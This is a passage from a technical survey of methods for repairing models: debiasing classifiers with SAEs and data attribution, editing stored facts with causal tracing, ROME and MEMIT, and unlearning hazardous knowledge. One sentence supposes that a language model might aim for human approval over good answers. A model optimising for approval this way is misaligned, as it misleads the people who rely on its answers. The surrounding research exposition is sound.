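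AUTO-D3M assumes that the classifier's predictions for a neglected group depend on different training examples from its predictions for everyone else. For each class, Jain and colleagues found the direction in which the validation examples' TRAK scores varied most (the first principal component). They split the class in two along this direction, with 35% of the examples in the lower-performing group, and then ran D3M with these groups in place of hand-labeled ones.

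AUTO-D3M reached 81.0% on Waterbirds, 83.8% on CelebA-Blond, 76.0% on CelebA-Age and 75.0% on MultiNLI. On CelebA-Age it did very slightly better than D3M did with real labels. For MultiNLI, the researchers inspected several components and chose the one that separated sentences with and without negation, so that result was not fully automatic.

The researchers also tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories with no group labels. For strawberries, the component was related to whether the fruit was on a plate, and worst-group accuracy rose from 35.6% to 50.5%. For red wolves, it was related to coat color, and worst-group accuracy rose from 22.6% to 39.3%, or to 52.4% when the researchers sorted the validation photos of wolves into groups by hand. Overall accuracy on ImageNet barely changed. The figures for strawberries and wolves are rough because each category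 has only 50 test photos.

### The two repairs on one scale

The classifiers had very different error rates before repair, so the best way to compare the repairs is by fix rate, which here means the rise in worst-group accuracy divided by the original error.

| Repair | Test | Worst-group accuracy | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, ablation only | Biographies | 24.4% → 76.0% | 68% |
| SHIFT, classifier refitted | Biographies | 24.4% → 89.0% | 85% |
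| D3M | Waterbirds | 57.9% → 87.2% | 70% |
| D3M | CelebA-Blond | 45.9% → 90.0% | 82% |
| D3M | CelebA-Age | 56.7% → 75.6% | 44% |
| D3M | MultiNLI | 67.2% → 76.0% | 27% |
| AUTO-D3M | Waterbirds | 57.9% → 81.0% | 55% |
| AUTO-D3M | CelebA-Blond | 45.9% → 83.8% | 70% |
| AUTO-D3M | CelebA-Age | 56.7% → 76.0% | 45% |
| AUTO-D3M | MultiNLI | 67.2% → 75.0% | 24% |

At their best the two methods look about equally good. But this is not a head-to-head test.

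The biggest difference is that gender predicted the label perfectly in the biographies, while each of the D3M datasets contained some counterexamples. SHIFT also used a pretrained language model, while the CelebA classifiers were small image networks trained from scratch. D3M's only language test was on MultiNLI, where it removed the least error.

The two methods also require different kinds of work. SHIFT needed 19 SAEs, which the researchers trained on about 2 billion tokens each, and a person to read the features. D3M needed group labels for a validation set and many training runs for the TRAK scores. Some of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. The oracle for the biographies still misclassified 8.1% of its worst group, so SHIFT with refitting closed about 96% of the gap that balanced data would have closed.

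### When the bias is perfect

D3M could not have passed the biography test because it works by deleting training examples, and the biographies included no counterexamples, meaning female professors or male nurses. If 50 of 1,000 biographies were counterexamples, a classifier that guesses by gender would be wrong 5% of the time. Deleting 900 of the other 950 would make it wrong on half of what remained, and training would push it to find a better rule. Without counterexamples, guessing by gender is always right, no matter which biographies are deleted.

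The same holds for reweighting. If gender and profession match in every example, predicting from gender and predicting from profession both give zero error under any weights. Deleting the biographies with the most obvious gender cues might still tilt the classifier toward profession by making gender harder to detect, but gender and profession would match in every remaining example.

D3M also needs validation examples from the group that the classifier fails on. If no examples of female professors are available, it has no loss to compute for them and no scores to average. AUTO-D3M doesn't need group labels, but it still needs examples from the group.

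Ablation avoids this because it changes the information the classifier can use and leaves the examples alone. However, the researchers had to supply the information that gender is the wrong signal, because nothing in the circuit marks the "née" feature as bad and the "nurse" feature as good. The SAE gave them a list of separate, readable features to judge.

The separation probably also comes partly from the training data. Pythia-70M was trained on a broad collection of text, which surely mentions some female professors and male nurses, so its training favored representing gender and profession in different directions. Training a network from scratch on the biased biographies would not have favored this separation, and ablation might then have removed both signals together.

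Marks and colleagues give two reasons to care about such an extreme case. First, examples of different classes sometimes come from different sources, as when sick and healthy patients' scans come from different hospitals, and then the source predicts the label. Second, if people giving feedback to a language model approve of an answer exactly when it is good, a model that aims for good answers and one that aims for approval would fit the training data equally well. Deleting examples would not solve that problem either.

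Adding data would help if the right data exists. The oracle, a classifier trained on all four groups, scores 91.9%, about three points higher than SHIFT with refitting. The missing biographies were easy to find in this experiment because the researchers had deliberately left them out.

A small number of examples may be enough. The worst group in Waterbirds has 56 training examples and 133 validation examples. Jain and colleagues compared D3M with DFR, a method that keeps the trained network and refits only its last layer on a balanced validation set. On Waterbirds, DFR scored 89.0% and D3M scored 87.2%, a difference they attribute to the extra examples, but D3M beat DFR on both CelebA tests.

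An engineer whose data has no biographies of female professors could also create some by copying each biography and swapping the names and pronouns. Neither team tested this. It would teach the classifier to ignore the swapped words, but other signs of gender would remain, as they did when De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted such words. The engineer would also need to know in advance that gender is the problem, whereas someone using SHIFT can discover the bias while reading the features.

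### SHIFT as an automated test

Having a person read every feature is slow, so Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the judge instead. They measured its agreement with human ratings by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they adjusted the prompt, kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, which is only moderate agreement. The judge tended to miss features that were related to a concept. Using it affected SHIFT scores less than this might suggest, since scores with and without the judge had a correlation of 0.81.

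Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, dropped the judge. Their version trains a probe to detect gender, ablates the features that contribute most to the probe (usually 20), and measures how well the biased classifier now predicts profession. It covers four pairs of professions, such as surgeon and psychologist, and four pairs of product categories in Amazon reviews, where the misleading signal is whether the review is positive. The score is

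(accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (oracle accuracy − accuracy before)

so 0 means no improvement and 1 means as good as training on the right signal. On this scale, the original SHIFT result without refitting would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

The automated test takes only about six minutes per SAE after setup, but it loses SHIFT's main advantage because its probe needs gender labels. An engineer who has those labels and a balanced dataset could train a fair classifier directly, so the test is more useful for evaluating SAEs than for repairing classifiers.

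The test suggests that bigger SAEs may not make such repairs easier. With most designs, SAEs with more features scored worse, probably because a large SAE splits a broad concept into many narrow ones, so ablating 20 features leaves much of the concept in place. Larger SAEs still scored worse when the researchers ablated more features. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow features together. It generally improved with size on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, but its advantage did not appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

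Other researchers have used the biography task to promote new kinds of SAE. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trained SAEs specialized for a particular subject and reported a 12.5% increase in worst-group accuracy, although it used labels rather than human judgment to choose the features. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the automated test to evaluate combinations of SAEs.

### Larger models and a simpler rival

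Pythia-70M is tiny, so it matters whether SHIFT works on larger models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and compares SHIFT with the paper's own method, CircuitLasso.

CircuitLasso replaces the ablation estimates with a regression. For the biographies, it fits a linear classifier to the SAE features at one layer, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients toward zero. A person then inspects the features with the largest coefficients and sets the gender-related ones to zero. As with SHIFT, refitting the classifier afterward is optional.

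Another method in the comparison, concept bottleneck probing, uses no SAE at all. The engineer writes down 20 words connected with the two jobs, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation". The classifier sees only how similar the model's activations for a biography are to its activations for each word. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
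|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT, ablation only | 76.0% | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT, refitted | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso, ablation only | 75.8% | 50.5% | 69.8% |
| CircuitLasso, refitted | 88.7% | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 67.7% | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 91.4% | 91.7% | 90.5% |

Ablation alone reduced error much less on the Gemma models. On Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT removed only 41% of the worst-group error, against 68% on Pythia-70M. But the classifier's answers matched gender only 51.6% of the time, so the ablation had removed the bias and the remaining errors were of another kind. A plausible explanation is that removing the gender features shifted the classifier's balance, so that it assigned too many people of both sexes to the same job.

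Refitting the classifier solved this and removed 92% of the worst-group error. The information about profession was evidently still there, but the old classifier was no longer using it properly. The optional fourth step therefore looks close to essential in larger models. The result also suggests some caution about SAEBench scores, because that test does not refit the classifier and might give a low score to an SAE that separated the concepts well.

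After refitting, SHIFT and CircuitLasso were within about a point of each other on every model, and both were close to the classifier trained on balanced data. On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso found its features in 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT. Yin and colleagues didn't count the time a person spends reading the features, which is probably longer. At two minutes each, the 71 features SHIFT selected would take more than two hours to read.

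In this experiment, CircuitLasso repaired the classifier using only a list of readable features and a measure of which ones the classifier used. It examined a single layer and did not trace how gender information moved through the network, which leaves open how much mechanistic explanation the repair needs. Yin and colleagues describe the result as a demonstration of usefulness rather than a test of multilayer circuits.

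The concept bottleneck took even less work, with no SAEs to train and no features to read. It lagged well behind on Pythia-70M but tied for the best result on Gemma-2-9B. However, someone must write down the right words beforehand. This is easy when classifying nurses and professors, but much harder for a judgment such as whether an answer is honest, because the engineer may not know which cues the model should use.

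## Controlled experiments on editing stored facts

Correcting a wrong fact in a language model takes more than getting a biased classifier to stop using a signal. The model has to give a new answer, however the question is worded, and keep its other facts intact. Researchers have tried to achieve this by finding the layers that store a fact and rewriting the weights there. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) explains that so much editing research uses facts because each has a subject, a relation and an answer, which makes it clear what to change and how to measure the result. It is still an open question whether the findings hold for other things that models learn.

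### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find which activations carry a fact. It runs the model three times on one prompt:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and gives "Seattle" a high probability. The researcher saves every activation.
2. The researcher adds random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle" and runs it again. The probability of "Seattle" collapses.
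3. The researcher repeats the noisy run but overwrites one activation, at one token and one layer, with its saved value. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carries much of the fact.

The tracing effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Like ablation, tracing measures an indirect effect, but its input is a damaged prompt.

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs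 recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed the subject's full name.

### ROME and MEMIT

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) turns this conclusion into a repair. It treats one weight matrix W in a middle-layer MLP as a lookup table. The activation that enters the matrix is the key, and the output is the value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

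1. Compute the key k* for "Space Needle", averaged over random texts that end with the name.
2. Search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that k* now gives v*, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

The new matrix is

W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

where C summarizes the keys found in a sample of Wikipedia text, and Λ is the gap between the new value and the old one, suitably scaled. The formula also shows where side effects come from. Suppose C is the identity matrix and k* is (1, 0). A subject with the key (0, 1) keeps its old value exactly, but one with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change. Subjects with similar keys are therefore the likeliest to change by accident.

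*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, a method that inserts thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. The researchers used causal tracing to choose layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

Both papers used CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table shows how often the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, how often it did so when the prompt was rephrased, and how often it still gave the true answer the higher probability for similar, unedited subjects.

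| | New answer | Rephrased | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 XL, one edit at a time** | | | |
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| **GPT-J, 10,000 edits** | | | |
| No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
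| ROME, applied repeatedly | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

Inserting falsehoods is a hard test, but a second test on GPT-J, which used 10,000 true facts, is closer to the kind of repair an engineer would want. MEMIT raised accuracy from 26.4% to 96.7%, a fix rate of about 96%, while fine-tuning raised it to 69.6%. MEMIT took 7.4 hours to make 10,000 CounterFact edits, or under three seconds per fact, while fine-tuning took about half an hour.

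The edits work in only one direction, so changing where the Space Needle is does not change the model's answer about Seattle's famous landmark. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied edits to GPT-J one after another and found that both ROME and MEMIT increasingly damaged other facts and earlier edits, although MEMIT lost almost three times fewer of its earlier edits than ROME.

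### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as evidence that they had found where facts are stored. When they tried editing different layers, the edits that best survived rephrasing were in the middle of the network, where average tracing effects were also high. But two averages can peak at the same layers even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help with editing it.

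In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing with editing on 652 individual facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact and used ROME to edit it separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, some as early as layers 1 to 3 and others at layers 16 to 20.

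The size of the tracing effect at a layer was a poor predictor of how well an edit there worked, although the two should be related if tracing shows where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between them was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The researchers also used regression to predict what fraction of the possible rise in the new answer's probability each edit achieved. The layer number alone explained 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

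ROME averaged above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variation in edit success may simply reflect failure at the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. For success on rephrased prompts, the layer number explained only 27.9% of the variation, and adding tracing raised this only to 30.3%. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the near-perfect scores.

Replacing a fact might also be the wrong test, since knowing where a fact is could matter more for erasing it. Hase and colleagues tried five editing tasks, each with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning:

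| Task | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added, in points of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Give a new, false answer | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the noisy prompt produced | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Give the true answer despite a noisy subject | 3.2 |

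Causal tracing helped most with fact forcing, which copies its setup and has little practical use. Results were similar for another model, another dataset, a localization method that sets activations to zero, and the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

The layers that carry a fact need not be the best ones to change. Hase and colleagues suggest this is because a model builds up information about a subject over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test this explanation.

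Causal tracing may still be right about where the information is. The choice of layer made a large difference to the result, but tracing didn't predict which layer was best for a given fact. On average, tracing had also been a good guide to editing MLPs and using the last token of the subject's name. The experiments covered only whole layers, short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so they cannot rule out that a more detailed explanation would help.

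Another objection to tracing is that an engineer could try the edits directly in less time. On one GPU, Hase and colleagues needed about twelve hours to trace the 652 facts, but only about eight to edit all of them at eight layers with one method.

### Where the model looks a fact up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) share these doubts about causal tracing but defend localization. They argue that a model recalls a fact in two stages. Early MLPs look up the fact and add it to the subject's activations, and later components extract it in the form the prompt requires. Methods that score components by their effect on the output tend to select the later ones. Training those may stop the model from giving the fact in response to one kind of prompt but not another, such as a multiple-choice question.

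To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained probes on the activations at every layer to predict which sport each of 1,567 athletes plays: basketball, baseball or football. The probes' accuracy rose sharply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so the researchers selected the MLPs in those layers.

This approach wouldn't work for CounterFact because its answers don't fall into a few categories. The researchers instead used path patching, which changes the signal along one connection in the network and leaves the others alone. They first found the parts of the network that affected the answer directly, then measured how much each MLP affected the answer through those parts. They kept the MLPs whose effect was above a cutoff.

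Correcting a fact this way takes a good deal of work. The team needed separate probes or path patching for each model, and they built on earlier researchers' detailed account of how a smaller model recalls athletes' sports. They also used judgment in leaving out some attention heads. The probes suggested that these heads might help with the lookup, but earlier work attributed that role mainly to MLPs. Fine-tuning the whole model instead requires no such analysis.

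Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the chosen weights so that the model would give new answers, with further training objectives to preserve other facts and general language ability. In one task they gave 16 or 64 athletes a wrong sport. In another they changed every player of one sport to a golfer, and in a third they edited 16 or 64 CounterFact facts. Training nearly any choice of weights produced the new answers on the original prompts. But with 16 or 64 athletes, training the lookup MLPs beat every other choice by more than 40% at giving the new answer to multiple-choice questions. It also did best on multiple choice for CounterFact, with slightly fewer accidental changes to similar facts. The methods differed little at changing a whole sport to golf.

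The results for a related task, making the model forget which athletes play basketball, show how much of the advantage is over ordinary training. The check for side effects is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Weights trained | Still says basketball | Still picks it in multiple choice | Other athletes correct | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |
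| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Parts chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Parts chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |

Choosing parts by their effect on the output was clearly worse than training everything. Choosing the lookup MLPs was better than training everything, but only by 8.6 points on multiple choice and 1.8 points on MMLU. With four options, random guessing would pick basketball 25% of the time, so both methods had removed any preference for the old answer.

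The relearning results show a similar pattern. After editing 16 or 64 athletes, Guo and colleagues retrained the model on the correct sports of half of them and tested it on the other half. The model recovered as much as 63% of the lost information when they had edited parts chosen by causal tracing, and about 20% when they had edited the lookup MLPs. But in the appendix, they describe unlocalized training, and even training randomly chosen weights, as "competitive" with editing the lookup MLPs. On CounterFact, the model recovered no more than 7% after any method, so the test could hardly distinguish the methods.

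Guo and colleagues also fitted probes to the edited models. The early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly after edits based on causal tracing, and represented it least after lookup edits. This supports the two-stage account, although the test slightly favors the lookup method because the researchers had used probes to choose that method's layers.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact shows which layer to edit, and mainly measured whether the new answer became likely. Guo and colleagues chose one set of layers for a whole task and asked whether the change still held in a new question format. Their lookup layers for sports are also close to layers 3 to 8, which MEMIT edits in GPT-J because of average tracing effects. Some of the poor results for causal tracing may have occurred because Guo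 and colleagues used it to train the highest-scoring parts anywhere in the network.

### Later tests of localization

One problem with tracing individual facts is that the result depends on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with another wording and to layer 20 with a third. An engineer who wants to correct the fact for all wordings has no obvious reason to prefer one of these layers.

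Engineers may not need to choose a separate layer for each fact they edit. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts from five datasets at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. In most cases, a single fixed layer per model and dataset worked almost as well as the best layer for each fact. The fixed layer did comparatively badly on a set of biographies in GPT-2 XL, but it still scored 82.6%, against 89.0% for the best layer per fact and 68.9% for the layer picked using causal tracing. Engineers can find a good fixed layer by testing edits on a tenth of the data.

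Datta and colleagues also tested a faster way to choose which layer to edit, borrowed from training-data attribution. For each layer, they computed the gradients for the old and new answers and took their dot product, then chose the layer with the largest total. This was at least 30 times faster than trying every layer, while causal tracing was sometimes no faster. The gradient method usually chose better layers than causal tracing, which still did better than choosing at random.

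Editing a well-chosen layer doesn't ensure that the model applies the new fact to related questions. With layers chosen by the gradient method, edits to GPT-2 XL scored 98.5% on the original questions in one dataset and 81.5% on rephrased ones, but only 47.6% on related questions, a measure called portability. Gemma 3 12B scored 52.0% on portability.

Evidence from other kinds of model is mixed:

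- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing effects closely matched editing success across layers, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream the correlation was 0.33, even though three localization methods agreed with one another about where recall happened.
- *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave better edits.
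- *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers of Gemma 3. Tracing raised one measure of generalization from 70.9% to 75.0%, but lowered a measure of how well the edit left other facts alone from 19.8% to 17.4%.

Tracing is still a common way to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) uses it to pick six neighboring layers for each model, and finds that the tracing peak in one model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. Tracing is better supported as a way to choose a range of layers for a model than as a way to choose one layer for each fact.

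All these studies have to infer where a fact is stored. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) instead chose the location themselves. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on text that included personal details of invented people. They split the people into six groups, assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, and let the group's details change only those weights. They then tried to remove the details of three groups with existing methods, and checked whether the methods changed the weights assigned to those groups.

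The existing methods mostly did not single out the weights that held the unwanted details. Precision was measured as the chance that a weight holding those details would score higher for change than a weight that did not, so 50% is no better than guessing. For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise existing method, SimNPO, scored 51.5%. It still removed the addresses almost as well as an "oracle" method that the researchers had told which weights to change, so suppressing the answers didn't require accurate localization. But after further training on other people's details, the oracle's model leaked the fewest of the removed addresses. For phone and license numbers, SimNPO resisted this attack as well as the oracle did.

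This is the best evidence that editing the correct location can make a repair last, but the setup favors localization. The details to remove and the details to keep were in separate weights, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in ordinary models may not be so localized. The separation itself may account for some of the benefit. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and three unlearning algorithms fixed. With all three, removing knowledge did less damage to other knowledge in models that represented the two more separately.

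### Tracing a fact to documents

An engineer can also correct a fact by finding the training documents the model learned it from, correcting them and training again. Akyürek and colleagues called the first step fact tracing in their 2022 paper *Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They tested whether attribution methods could find training examples that state the same fact as the model's answer. Methods based on gradients and on internal activations both did worse than BM25, a standard search formula that doesn't use the language model. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

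One reason is that the test suits word matching. A sentence stating that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris will nearly always contain "Eiffel" and "Paris", and few other sentences contain both. Influence methods instead estimate how much a document changed the model's answer.

Gradients also shrink as a model learns. If the model gives the correct next word a probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that word's logit is p − 1. At p = 0.5 its size is 0.5, and at p = 0.99 it is 0.01. A document can therefore get a low attribution score because the model has learned it well. Redundancy among documents makes this worse.

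Later methods have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on over 160 billion tokens. BM25 was still better at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that affected the model's answer. These two kinds of passage overlapped more as models and training sets grew. Some influential passages didn't state the fact but reinforced general expectations, such as those about names. The partial matches that Sindlinger and colleagues found, which mentioned only one of the two things a fact connects, may be of this kind.

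The better tool therefore depends on what went wrong. If false statements in the training data caused the error, a keyword search is an easy way to find them. If the model guessed a person's birthplace from their surname, there may be no false statement, and adding documents with the right answer would work better. Influence scores could help tell these cases apart. Deleting the documents that state a fact may not remove it from the model, as Sindlinger and colleagues found with their Wikipedia model.

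Retraining a large model to correct one fact would be far too expensive, so corrections to its training documents usually have to wait for the next training run. A weight edit takes seconds and can serve until then, provided the engineer also tests it on related questions.

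## Controlled experiments on unlearning knowledge and toxic language

Unlearning aims to remove an answer from a model without replacing it, whereas editing replaces an old answer with a new one. A company might use unlearning because someone has asked it to delete their data, or because the model contains information that could help people cause harm. Researchers use the term "unlearning" for two different goals, and a method can achieve one but not the other.

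### Two goals with one name

The first goal is a model that behaves as if it had never seen certain training examples. Let S be the training set, F the examples to forget, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, define exact unlearning as

U(A(S), F) = A(S without F)

The equals sign means that both sides give the same probability distribution over models. Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. For any set of possible models O,

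Pr[U(A(S), F) in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S without F) in O] + δ

and the same must hold with the two sides swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no kind of model can be more than about 11% likelier after unlearning than after retraining, or the reverse.

The second goal is a model that no longer shows some knowledge or ability, regardless of which data that knowledge or ability came from. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) call this concept erasure in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*. They want to change the weights so that the model does no better than chance on questions about a concept such as Harry Potter, keeps its other knowledge, and doesn't easily relearn what it lost.

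The two goals can conflict. Suppose a fan site asks a developer to remove its pages from a model. A model retrained without those pages would still be able to identify Harry Potter, because thousands of other pages mention him. Under the first goal, the developer's model should therefore still answer questions about him after the removal.

The first goal favors data methods by definition, because its target is the result of retraining on different data, which training-data attribution tries to predict. A mechanistic explanation may show where the model stores its knowledge of Harry Potter, but not how much of that knowledge it would have had without the fan site. Both approaches can pursue the second goal, because only the model's final behavior counts.

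### Predicting the retrained model

Many methods for the first goal fine-tune the model to raise its loss on the forgotten examples while keeping the loss low on the rest. The loss on each forgotten example should rise only to the level it would have in a model retrained without those examples, but nobody knows that level without retraining. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem. Examples reach their target levels at different times, so whenever the engineer stops, the loss will be too high on some and too low on others.

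Their solution, datamodel matching, estimates the targets:

1. Fit a linear datamodel for each forgotten example and for a sample of the others. It gives the contribution βᵢ(x) of every training example i to the model's output on x.
2. Subtract the contributions of the forgotten examples from the current output f(x). The target is h(x) = f(x) − Σ βᵢ(x), over every i in F.
3. Fine-tune the model until its outputs match the targets.

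Suppose a classifier's score for the right label on a photo it should forget is 3.0, and the photos to be forgotten contribute 1.2 of that. The target is then 1.8, and fine-tuning stops once the score falls to it. If the remaining data contains many similar photos, the contribution might be only 0.1, and the score should hardly change.

Georgiev and colleagues tested datamodel matching on image classifiers by comparing the outputs of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. The method came close to full retraining. Older methods often produced models further from the retrained ones than the original model was before unlearning. When the researchers used a retrained model's real outputs as targets, fine-tuning took less than 5% of the compute of full retraining, while partial retraining needed more than 60% to do as well on the forgotten photos.

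These figures leave out the compute used to fit the datamodels, which required training between 1,000 and 40,000 models. A developer can reuse the datamodels for later requests, but for a single request it would be better to retrain once. Estimating the contributions with TRAK took about a thousandth of the compute and gave a worse match, though still a better one than the older methods gave.

The datamodels also had to include the effects of examples on one another. When they included only each photo's effect on the model's answer for that same photo, the method worked for randomly chosen forget sets but not for sets of related photos, which are more like a real unlearning request. The method is hard to extend to language models because it would need a prediction for every possible next token.

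### Leaving a topic out of pretraining

Developers who know in advance what a model shouldn't learn can remove it from the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to hazardous biology.

The filter selected documents by topic and used no attribution scores. It first kept every document with fewer than two terms from a word list, which was over 90% of the data. A small classifier trained on labeled documents then determined which of the rest to remove. The classifier used about 0.83% as much compute as training the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

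The researchers also had to make the test harder to guess. On the original multiple-choice questions, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored at chance. On multiple choice, they scored above chance and suppressed the knowledge slightly less well than models repaired by circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text.

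The filter had a big advantage in the relearning tests. Filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the topic, more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

This comparison is unusually direct because the models had the same architecture and were evaluated on the same tests. But circuit breaking changes activations at several preselected layers without first locating the knowledge, so the comparison doesn't test mechanistic explanations.

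O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of general ability, though they acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss. The filtered models could still use hazardous information if the prompt contained it. Circuit breaking was better at preventing this, so the two methods work well together.

Adding data was less successful. The researchers wrote false versions of the hazardous documents and mixed them into the last stage of training, hoping that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. Instead, these documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess.

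Filtering takes little extra compute if a developer is about to pretrain a model anyway. For a finished model, it means starting again.

### Suppressing features while the model runs

An engineer who can't retrain a model might instead find the features that respond to a topic and suppress them. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on two Gemma chat models with about 2 billion parameters each in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. They chose SAE features that were often active on hazardous biology text and rarely active on Wikipedia text. To make sure the models already knew the answers, they used only questions that a model got right under all 24 orderings of the four options.

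Setting features to zero was ineffective. In one case, a feature related to evolution and adaptation was active on the right answer, but the model still gave that answer a probability above 99% when the feature was set to zero. The researchers had to lower the feature to about −20 before the model changed its answer, and it then chose a wrong option with more than 99% confidence. This looks more like replacing an answer than forgetting one, because a model that lacked the knowledge would have been unsure.

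Farrell and colleagues also tried using the SAE to detect the topic but then pushing the activations in the direction of a random feature. In the newer model, Gemma 2, this worked much worse than using the real feature, so the direction mattered. In the older model it worked about as well, so the SAE may have served mainly to detect the topic, after which almost any large push would spoil the answer.

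The main competing method was RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which fine-tunes a model so that unwanted text produces activations in a random direction. On Gemma 2, suppressing features removed about as much knowledge as RMU and raised the loss on ordinary web text less. However, it hurt performance more on unrelated multiple-choice questions.

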